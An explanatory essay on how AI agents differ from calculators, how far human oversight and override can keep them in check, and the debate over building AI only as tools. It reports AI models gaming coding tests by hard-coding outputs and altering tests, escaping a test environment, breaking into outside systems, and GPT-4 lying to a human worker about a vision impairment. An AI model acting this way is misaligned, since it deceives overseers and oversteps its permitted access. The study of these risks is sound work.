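# Why AI Systems Differ from Calculators, and Whether They Could Gain Control of Society's Institutions

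## How an AI agent differs from a calculator, and what counts as control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as answering questions, writing, programming, planning and recognising what is in a picture. Most current systems are built around an AI model, a large network of numbers whose behaviour comes from training on data and feedback. Businesses and governments first used these systems for advice, but increasingly let them carry out the work as well. People disagree about whether this could lead to AI systems controlling markets, ministries or power grids.

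Some AI systems are tools, as calculators are, and others are not. A tool in this sense is a device or program that produces a result when someone uses it and leaves all further action to that person. People often argue that AI could not gain control of society's institutions because it is only a tool, but this argument depends on AI systems being tools in this sense. The easiest way to see how the two kinds of system differ is to give several machines the same job.

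### One request, three machines

Suppose the manager of a small office wants to cut the electricity bill.

With a calculator, the manager finds last month's bill, enters 6,000 kilowatt-hours times 25 cents, and gets $1,500. A second calculation shows that using a tenth less would save $150. The calculator produces only these two numbers, while the manager chooses what to calculate and takes any action that follows.

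The manager can type "cut our electricity bill" directly into a chatbot. It might reply with a list of ideas, such as checking whether the heating runs at night or comparing suppliers' prices. The manager can also paste in the bill, get an estimate, and ask for a draft letter to the supplier. A chatbot does much more than a calculator, because the manager no longer has to know which questions to ask, and its list will influence which options the manager considers. But somebody still has to make the changes, such as turning down the heating.

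An AI agent is an AI system to which someone gives a goal, and which then chooses and carries out a series of actions, adjusting them to what happens. Say the manager gives one the same sentence, along with access to the electricity account, the heating controls, the office email and a payment card. The next fortnight might go like this:

1. The agent downloads a year of meter readings. The office turns out to use half as much power at two in the morning as it does at noon.
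2. It opens the heating schedule, finds that the heating runs until midnight, and resets it to stop at seven.
3. It reads the meter again the next day. Night-time use has fallen less than the schedule change should have produced, so it emails the staff to ask what stays on overnight. Someone mentions the air conditioning in the server cupboard.
4. It raises the target temperature in the cupboard by three degrees and checks the meter again.
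5. It writes to two rival suppliers, receives an offer that expires on Friday, and signs a two-year contract.

The one sentence the manager typed mentioned none of these steps. The manager would probably have welcomed the new heating schedule, might have wanted to talk to the technician about the servers, and would surely have wanted to see the contract first.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which presents the nonprofit evaluator's measurements of AI agents, describes an agent as a model plus a "scaffold", meaning ordinary software that gives the model tools and manages the exchange. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model produces text that names an action, such as reading the meter. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back so the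 model can choose the next action. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message that the work is finished or the run reaches a preset limit on time or text.

A chatbot and an agent may therefore contain the same model. They differ in the loop and the connections, both of which a programmer can add in an afternoon. The fact that a model "only produces text" is little reassurance, since developers can change the software around it to act on that text. Customers ask for agents, so developers want to make this change, and the largest AI companies have advertised agents since at least 2025.

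### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Engineers designed every step by which a calculator multiplies, so if it gives the wrong product, they can find the faulty line or circuit. People once expected AI to work the same way. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) explained that a researcher who wanted a machine to imitate human behaviour had to specify that behaviour. The article also reported that this is difficult because people often cannot state the basis of their own judgements.

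Learning is the way round this, and it was already in use. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described how it worked in programs that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each possible move with a formula along these lines:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained or lost) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the pieces)

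It then plays the move with the highest score. The programmer picks the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and they never change. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those. The programmer still chooses the factors but no longer sets their weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer.

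Modern AI models take this much further, because nobody supplies the factors either. The network starts with billions of random weights. Training adjusts them gradually so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The model then attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever produced high scores. The developers specify the data, the scoring and the procedure, but they find out how the model behaves by testing it afterwards.

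Behavior that scores well can differ from what the developers wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When this model, released by Anthropic in early 2025, had to write code that would pass a set of tests, it occasionally returned the values the tests expected without solving the general problem. Anthropic also caught it altering the tests, and users complained that it scattered these cheats through different files. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but a check based only on whether the tests pass rewards cheats as readily as solutions.

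The supplement concludes more broadly that training models to be more effective tends to make them more "driven". Some cheating on coding tests is weak evidence for that, but it is good evidence against the idea that a learned system does only what people tell it to do. The cheating also differs from a calculator malfunction, since every multiplication in the network may have been correct.

### An open range of actions

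A thermostat is harder to distinguish from an AI agent than a calculator is because, like an agent, it runs in a loop. It measures the temperature, switches the boiler, and measures again, for years without further instruction. People don't worry about this because a thermostat can only turn a boiler on or off.

An agent that can write code, browse the web and send messages has no such short list. It can combine these abilities in ways that the person who set it up did not think of. In another of the supplement's examples, OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. In 2026, several companies' agents went much further and broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

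People can narrow the agent's range of actions again. The office manager could let the agent read the heating schedule but not change it, and could withhold the payment card. Each restriction also rules out some of the work the manager wanted the agent to do. The most extreme version of this approach is the proposal that developers should build only AI that answers questions and never acts.

### Many steps without instruction

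A calculator performs one operation and waits. How far an agent can get by itself varies from model to model, and researchers have found a rough way to measure it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), a team at METR, proposed the "50% time horizon": the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and then tried AI models on the same ones. METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is roughly

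p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. METR had warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable. The ratio between the two figures is therefore only approximate.

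METR explains that a 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the agent works alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The measure is relevant to the comparison with a calculator because an agent has to keep choosing sensible next steps to finish such a task, without a person supplying them.

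It also fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the tests overstate its ability because METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks inside AI companies also seem harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the company's agents completed 23% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October this had doubled to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the October figure was 35%. OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but on this evidence the length of real research task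 that agents complete half the time is nearer two or three hours than 27. Even two or three hours is a long time for a machine to go on acting without instruction.

### Dealing with people

In the office example, the agent was able to write to the staff and bargain with suppliers because its model was trained on human writing, which includes many requests, negotiations and excuses. From this training, it can predict how a person is likely to respond to a message and choose its messages accordingly.

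The best-known case, old by the field's standards, is in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which the supplement quotes. In one test, the model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model had been prompted to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

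An AI agent's lie in a test matters because people who supervise a machine depend on information about what it is doing, though one lie is not a plan to deceive a government. A calculator can mislead its user only by giving a wrong answer, while an agent may also be writing the progress reports that its supervisors rely on.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Arguments about whether machines could escape human direction are much older than these systems. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener criticized the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He thought people were wrong to infer from it that a machine must always remain open to human correction.

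Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand anything their machines do, but he argued that this understanding may come long after a machine has finished its job, too late for a correction to help. Being able to stop the machine is not enough either, because the operator of a fast machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because the patient receives no signals that a fall has begun.

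In Wiener's examples, machines do harm without rebelling. In one, a factory runs a program to make as many bottles as possible, and the owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

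Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts how newspapers eagerly took this up, casting Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would come to rule mankind. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of the checkers programs that learned, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves a passage in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. To think otherwise, he argued, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

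Samuel held this view for the rest of his life. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who blamed the computer for human failings. He conceded in the same drafts that computers had by then gone well beyond the limits Wiener had expected in the early 1950s.

Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel asked where a machine's purposes come from, and he was right that they come only from the people who build and train it. But his reply doesn't resolve Wiener's problem, which was whether people can correct a machine in time. The bottle factory example shows that this problem arises even if the machine has no will.

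Part of Samuel's reply is now out of date. He relied on the programmer having specified rules from which everything else followed, which was a fair description of nearly all the software in use in 1981. In a present-day model, the rules that people write are the rules of training. One can still say that the resulting behaviour "derives" from the developers' intentions, but then the word covers results that they did not foresee and spent months trying to remove. Wiener's speed argument is also limited, since it applies only where the machine is faster than its supervisors or where they are not looking. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener attributed the danger largely to people's "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

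### "It is only arithmetic"

A stronger, modern version of Samuel's position is that an AI model is itself a kind of calculator. This is correct as a description of what happens inside the computer. Running a model consists of a very large number of multiplications and additions, which a person could do by hand with enough pocket calculators and a few million years.

The argument goes wrong by inferring what a system can do from what it consists of. An aircraft's autopilot also does nothing but arithmetic, yet it can crash the aircraft because its results move the control surfaces. Similarly, the office agent's arithmetic leads to a new heating schedule and a signed contract. The argument would also need the premise that no system can, through arithmetic alone, pursue a goal through many steps or choose a message to suit its reader, but agents already do both.

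The objection has some merit against claims that a model is conscious or wants things as people do. What goes on inside the model is surely relevant to those claims, and the arithmetic may be a reason to doubt them. But they don't need to be settled here, because the manager has to deal with the two-year contract whether or not the model was conscious when it signed.

A better version of the argument is that people can inspect the arithmetic a computer does and switch it off. This is a claim about control, and whether it is true depends on the case. Wiener's point applies here, because being able to inspect a process in principle is of little use if the inspection takes a year and the process takes a minute.

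### Who answers for it

Others accept that AI has large effects but object to calling it an "agent" because of how the word affects responsibility. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI is an agent, not a tool, and could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025) rejects this in *AI is not an agent*, defining an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself and regulate its actions. Margaryan argues that machines cannot currently do these things, and that talk of machine agency takes agency away from ordinary people and actually gives it to those who design and control the machines. Margaryan thinks AI should remain a tool, firmly under human control.

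Some of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. In engineering, an agent only has to pursue a goal through a series of actions and adjust as it goes. Margaryan's definition is much stricter, so a system can be an agent in the engineering sense but not in Margaryan's.

The remaining claim is about who should answer for the results, and it seems right. If the office agent signs a ruinous contract, neither the manager who gave it the payment card nor the company that sold it as safe to use with one can escape responsibility by blaming the AI. But knowing who is responsible does not tell anyone how the agent will behave. The law holds a dog's owner liable for a bite precisely because the dog can bite without an order from the owner. Whether people call the dog a tool or an agent changes neither the danger nor the owner's liability. Margaryan's conclusion that AI *should* stay under human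 control is likewise a goal, and people can pursue it only if they know where AI is already under control and where it is not.

Harari's claim also has a gap, because an agent in the engineering sense may have little or no power. An agent that can only play chess will not take anything away from anyone. Whether an agent could do so depends on what it has access to.

### Levers, authority and control

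An AI's reach matters when it extends to the levers of society, the powers that affect large numbers of people: money, law, armed force, infrastructure and public information. The controls of a national power grid are such a lever, unlike the heating in one office.

The law or an organisation's rules assign each lever to someone, who then has formal authority over it. Someone else may make the decisions in practice. A minister who signs forty documents a day without reading them has formal authority over all forty, but the officials who drafted them have decided most of what they contain. A machine could end up in the officials' position without any change in the law, so judging who has control requires looking at who decides in practice as well as who has formal authority.

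Control, as distinct from formal authority, is the power to settle what happens. Three questions test for it.

Control depends partly on whose choice determines the outcome in practice. A person who approves every recommendation a system makes, and has neither the time nor the knowledge to do otherwise, has little control over the outcome.

*Who can stop it in time?* Stopping includes the override, a person's rejection or reversal of what an AI system has recommended or done. Wiener's argument amounts to a condition on it:

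time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

An off switch shortens only the third term. The office manager can reverse the heating schedule the next morning, and the only harm is one cold evening. The servers may overheat within an hour on a Sunday, when nobody is there to notice. The contract binds the office as soon as it is signed, so reacting quickly afterwards won't help.

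*Who can take the power back?* People may be able to stop a system but unable to manage without it afterward. Taking power back requires the legal right to do so, people who still know how to do the work, and another way to do it. If the office lets its building manager go because the agent runs everything, it can still dismiss the agent, but that right is less useful because the person who knew how to do the work is gone.

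A calculator's user decides what to calculate and what to do with the result. The user can stop at any moment, and usually has time to do so, because a wrong answer harms nobody until someone acts on it. The user has given the calculator no power that would need to be taken back, and if it breaks, can use a pencil or another calculator instead.

Even these answers depend on how the device is used. If an office's rules require clerks to pay whatever figure the device displays, without questioning it, the clerks no longer decide anything. The device is still a tool, with no loop, no learning and no open range of actions. The power lies with whoever wrote the rules and set up the calculation. If those people have moved on and nobody checks the calculation, a mistake in it can keep determining what people receive for a long time.

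## The proposal to build AI only as a tool

Developers could avoid many of the problems of AI agents by instead building systems that are as good as possible at working out what to do, and leaving a person to do it. People usually call these systems tool AI, and have argued since 2012 about whether they would be safe and whether anyone would settle for them.

The argument began with a long critique of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities. The institute was a small research group that worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It expected an AGI to pursue its own goals, and hoped to design one whose goals were "Friendly". Karnofsky objected that the institute had neglected a safer option, an AGI that does not act at all.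 A reader reposted this objection for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

### Karnofsky's scheme

Call the data a system has D, a possible action A, and the quantity the user wants to make as large as possible P. A tool follows two instructions:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D.
2. Report A to the user in a clear form, with its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well.

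An agent also follows two, and differs only in the last:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D.
2. Carry out A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. Its data are the road network and the traffic, and the actions are possible routes. It scores the routes on things like distance and delay and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, pick another or ignore the screen. A self-driving car makes the same calculation and then drives the route. If a bridge on the route closed this morning, a driver using Google Maps will see the barrier and turn round, while passengers in a self-driving car depend on the car to detect it.

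Karnofsky thought that this difference also removed any motive for deception. Google Maps may misunderstand a request and rank a bad route first, but it is programmed only to calculate and display routes. It isn't rewarded for getting the user to drive anywhere, so it has no reason to trick anyone. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", an AI that has goals and that people confine to answering questions. Some critics replied that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more data would help, can recommend collecting them and explain why.

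He then made two claims that are easy to confuse. He said a tool AGI is possible, because a programmer can leave out the instruction to execute wherever the calculation is a separate step in the code. He also said tool AGI should be "our default picture" of how AGI will work, since practically all the software he knew of could run as a tool and usually did.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered the same year. He agreed that a tool might be the best design, but disputed that it would be simple to build, that developers would naturally arrive at it, and that it was as safe as it sounded when described in English.

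Karnofsky described a program that runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. No program can do this for an open-ended problem. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but researchers needed about 30 years, new algorithms and a cluster of computers to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A system that could say how to cure a disease would need a way to work out what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a way to explain the result. An agent needs nearly all of this too. Leaving out the instruction to carry out the plan therefore saves little work, and having a person carry it out instead doesn't fix a mistake in the planner.

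Yudkowsky thought that Karnofsky, in judging what developers would choose, had considered only the software people notice, which is the software that talks to them. A computer moves data around its memory without the user's approval. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without first suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Consulting a person takes time and effort, so engineers do it only where the person's judgement is worth it.

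His argument about safety was that users may be unable to check a tool's recommendations. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full explanation was a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence. The user must either trust the prediction or give up the benefit. Developers might require the tool to recommend only plans that people can understand, but it will then search for plans that people find convincing, which can still be dangerous.

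Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, added that a catastrophic plan would appear on the list as a series of errands, such as funding a laboratory, running a program and writing to a politician. The user would be choosing between summaries of plans, so making those summaries honest is almost the whole problem. Armstrong also argued that a plan achieves nothing if people abandon it halfway, so the plans that score best will tend to be ones that people never want to stop, or cannot stop once they have begun.

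This last point depends on how the tool calculates P. Google Maps scores each route as if somebody will certainly drive it, so a route's persuasiveness does not affect its score. If a tool instead predicts how the user will react to each recommendation, persuasive recommendations score higher. Some of Armstrong's readers replied roughly this way, and they seem right about the kind of program Karnofsky had in mind, which displays results according to rules that a programmer wrote.

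Karnofsky's argument about Google Maps is a weaker defence of a modern chatbot, which composes its own explanations and learned how to do so partly from people's approval. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on the networks behind present-day AI, writes that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better in training than true text. A chatbot with no access to anything is still a tool in the plain sense, because it leaves every action to its user. But Karnofsky's argument treated Google Maps as trustworthy because nobody had optimised it to please, and that is not true of the chatbot.

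### What an approver costs

Even a perfectly honest tool has to compete with agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that it would lose for two separate reasons: agents would be faster and more intelligent.

The argument about speed starts with the person who has to approve each action. Suppose an AI system prepares a company's monthly accounts in 60 steps. Each step takes 4 seconds of computing, and the accountant needs 30 seconds to read and approve it.

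| Arrangement | Computing | Waiting for the accountant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 4 min | 0 | 4 min |
| Approval of every step | 4 min | 30 min | 34 min |
| Approval of every step, computer ten times faster | 0.4 min | 30 min | 30.4 min |
| Approval of three important steps | 4 min | 1.5 min | 5.5 min |

Approving every step makes the job more than eight times slower. It also makes a better computer nearly worthless. A tenfold improvement shortens the unsupervised job from 4 minutes to 24 seconds but shortens the supervised one by only about a tenth. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If the person accounts for a share h of the total time and the computer becomes s times faster, then

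overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

which can never exceed 1/h. In the accounts example h is 30/34, so no computer, however fast, could speed up the supervised job by more than 13%. Branwen's own figure is for a trading program in which a person causes half the delay. It can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the machine improves.

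Branwen also doubted that the approver keeps contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess may be a misleading guide, because its rules define exactly what counts as winning. The accountant may know that the company is about to sell a division when nobody has told the AI system. The accountant is then checking whether the system has the right goal as well as whether it has made a good decision.

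The table suggests two limits to the speed argument. First, requiring approval for only a few steps adds little delay, so a company can keep a person in charge of payments and contracts and still get most of the gain. Second, approval adds little to the total time when another part of the work is already slow. A drug trial takes years, so a day spent reviewing an AI system's choice of drug barely changes when patients get it. The pressure to remove human approval should be strongest in work that is fast, repetitive and entirely digital, and much weaker in experimental science.

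### Why acting helps a system learn

Branwen considered the other argument more important. An AI system that chooses its own actions, including what to look up, compute and try, becomes more intelligent than one that only answers from the data people give it.

Suppose somebody wants to find the melting point of a new plastic, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melted. A system that learns from tests other people ran at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand of them to get the answer to within a degree or so. A system that picks the temperatures can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. It needs only ten tests, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Branwen cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls in this way, from the order of 1/ε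 to the order of log(1/ε).

AlphaGo, the program for the board game Go, is an example of this in practice. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself, which let it try positions that were not in the collection and took it from professional to superhuman strength. Branwen also argues more generally that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

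But the actions on Branwen's list vary widely, from choosing which part of a picture to examine, to choosing training examples, to carrying out experiments in the world. AlphaGo played its games inside a computer and needed no access to the outside world. Developers can get much of the benefit without giving a system that access, and Karnofsky had allowed that a tool might have a small, fixed set of safe ways to fetch data. For other tasks, a system can get the useful information only by acting. In the office example, the agent found out about the air conditioning in the server cupboard by changing the heating schedule and reading the meter again. A tool could have found this out too, but only as fast as the manager carried out its suggestions.

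Branwen questions whether even Google Maps is only a tool. So many drivers follow its routes that its recommendations change the traffic it predicts. If it gives each driver the route that is quickest for that driver alone, they can all end up with slower trips. Each driver can still take a different route, but none of them chose the combined effect.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, disagreed about where competition leads. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and computing power. To design a bridge, one service might propose shapes, another calculate the loads and another check the drawings against building regulations. Because developing new services would itself be a service, progress could be very fast. The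 collection could do anything an AGI could, without any single system that makes long-term plans for itself.

Drexler's model is mostly a forecast and does not depend on a ban. He argues that the competitive pressure favours specialised systems. In Branwen's summary, narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

So far, the leading AI companies have sold general models rather than narrow services, and the same model can write a program, read a contract and answer a customer. Drexler's proposal is closer to how some businesses use these models, giving each a limited job and limited permissions. But a person or program still has to pass results between the services and decide what to do when one of them fails. If a person does this, they limit how fast the whole system can work, as Amdahl's law describes. If a program does it and keeps going until it reaches the goal,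 the program and the services together form an AI agent.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Karnofsky wanted developers to leave out the instruction to execute, but Bengio thinks the problem starts earlier, in how companies train the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a model which learns by imitating people will pick up human goals such as self-preservation, and that one which learns from rewards may find unintended ways to get them. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be trained in neither way and would choose no actions. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct.

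The proposed AI is meant to help human scientists, help researchers build more advanced AI safely, and act as a guardrail on other companies' agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause a given harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

The latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), is a formal safety argument. It makes two main changes to the usual way of training, one of which concerns the data. Each statement X in the training text is recorded as "this person wrote that X", and the system must separately assign a probability to X being true. It should then learn to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without copying them.

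The other change is that nothing in training may depend on the effects of the system's answers. If an AI system publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, for example, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the developers then reward the system for being right, they teach it to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on a fixed set of data, and would not even let developers choose between versions of it by how accurate each proved after release. A system trained this way, which they call "disinterested", can still predict a bank run but has never been rewarded for causing one.

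They then prove a bound of the form

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if it would be too likely to cause a specified harm even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any given level of accuracy, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented. The paper argues that R and C are small but does not measure them for a working system. R should be small because a serious harm would need many false reassurances that are consistent with one another, and ordinary errors rarely are. C should be small because training does not reward causing the harm.

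The argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, misuse by people, or the safety of an agent that somebody builds around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also do not yet have a finished method for converting ordinary text into the form they need. The exclusion of agents is important because a predictor is so easy to turn into one. As the 2025 paper explains, a user could ask the Scientist AI what to do to achieve some goal, do it, feed back what happened and ask again, which is the same loop that turns a chatbot into an agent.

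Bengio would forbid rewarding the predictor for outcomes in the world. He would also prefer that nobody build superintelligent agents before knowing how to control them, but his design covers the case where companies do so anyway. The guardrail is his practical answer to competition, since it lets a company keep its agents. It should also check actions faster than a person does. If each check took one second, the 60-step accounts job would take 5 minutes instead of 34.

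It would not be cheap to develop. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero, the nonprofit he set up in June 2025 to build it, started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). He plans to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. In an interview with Fortune covered in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. The 2025 paper concludes that only global coordination can end a race of this kind, and expresses hope that countries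 will agree more readily if they can have most of the benefits safely.

### Aguirre's gates

Anthony Aguirre starts from that coordination problem in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts.

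Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky does, to cover roughly any system that does not combine autonomy, generality and high capability. *Engineering the future* counts an auction-bidding program as acceptable because it is neither general nor very capable, although it acts without anyone's approval, and AlphaGo as acceptable because it is narrow. Systems with two of these properties would need much more care. Aguirre thinks people should make the key decisions themselves, and that where a system does act alone, its developer should have to state the probability that it exceeds its limits and justify that number. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually supply some of these guarantees, for example that an off switch works.

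He has four main ways of enforcing this:

- Companies would have to measure and report the computing they use.
- Governments would cap the computing that goes into training a model and into running it.
- Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not careless, while developers of safer systems would get legal protection.
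- The most capable systems would need proof of safety before anyone built them.

The caps are feasible, Aguirre argues, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and the chips themselves could enforce the limits.

Aguirre accepts that building AI only as a tool would delay cures for some diseases. He argues that companies and governments that fear falling behind misunderstand what they would gain, because an AGI would absorb their power rather than add to it. A race between the United States and China would then only determine which country loses control to AGI first. This argument will persuade only people who already believe that AGI would be uncontrollable. A government that thinks it could control one still has a strong reason to continue, which is presumably why Aguirre also wants caps and liability. A newer series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, keeps the same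 approach. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode from May 2026, lists purpose-built tools under human control, liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

### What companies chose

For about a decade, Karnofsky's view that AI would by default be built as a tool held up better than his critics had expected. The first AI systems that could discuss almost any subject were chatbots, which only answered questions. Many of those critics had assumed that only an agent could become that general.

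Karnofsky's claim that software usually runs as a tool, and that AGI probably would too, now looks wrong. Aguirre reported in March 2025 that the major companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". These companies have since sold agents that write software, use a web browser and handle correspondence, and longer unsupervised work has become a selling point. Karnofsky's claim that software *can* run as a tool is still mostly true, since chatbots remain very widely used and customers can set many agents to ask before they act.

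One reason is that he was extrapolating from software that could do little more than advise. Google Maps left the driving to people in 2012 because it could not drive. Once a system can do the work reliably enough, its owner has a reason to let it. Google, for example, had an AI that advised on cooling its data centres, and later let it control the cooling directly. Another reason is that agency is no longer just an instruction at the end of a program. According to Bengio, today's leading models go through "agentic training", in which they learn by trial and error to complete tasks by using software tools and dealing with people. A developer can still take the tools away afterwards, but the model, unlike a route planner, will have learned by acting.

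Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people. This now seems the least accurate part of his forecast. Conventional wisdom changed, so nobody had to defy it to build agents. Some of the best-known companies in the world sold them, mostly to ordinary customers who wanted a job done.

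### Possible is not the same as chosen

None of this shows that tool AI is impossible. Yudkowsky's objections show that a very capable tool would be hard to build and check, and Bengio is trying to answer them. Nobody will know whether a Scientist AI would perform as well as the leading agents until somebody trains one at full size. Branwen's arguments are about what people will choose, and the record since 2025 supports them. But rules can oppose the pressure Branwen describes. Customers can leave a company that sells only tools, unless the law holds every company to the same limits.

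Such a law would have to specify what it forbids, and an agent is hard to define by its hardware. Aguirre's caps would apply to a company that trains an enormous model, but not to a customer who turns a permitted model into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it a payment card. Aguirre can reply that he aims to keep the model too weak for this to matter much, and that may be a good answer to the risk of takeover by a superintelligence. It is less reassuring for a benefits office or a power company, where a system of ordinary ability can do serious damage if nobody is in a position to stop it. Somebody has to decide which actions still need a person's approval in each of these uses, and at present the decision is usually made by the organisation that saves money by removing the person.

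## Google's data centres: from advice to direct control of cooling

Google made this decision about cooling its data centres, the buildings full of servers that run services such as Search and YouTube. In 2016 an AI system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings and the operators applied them. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself.

### Advice that took too much work

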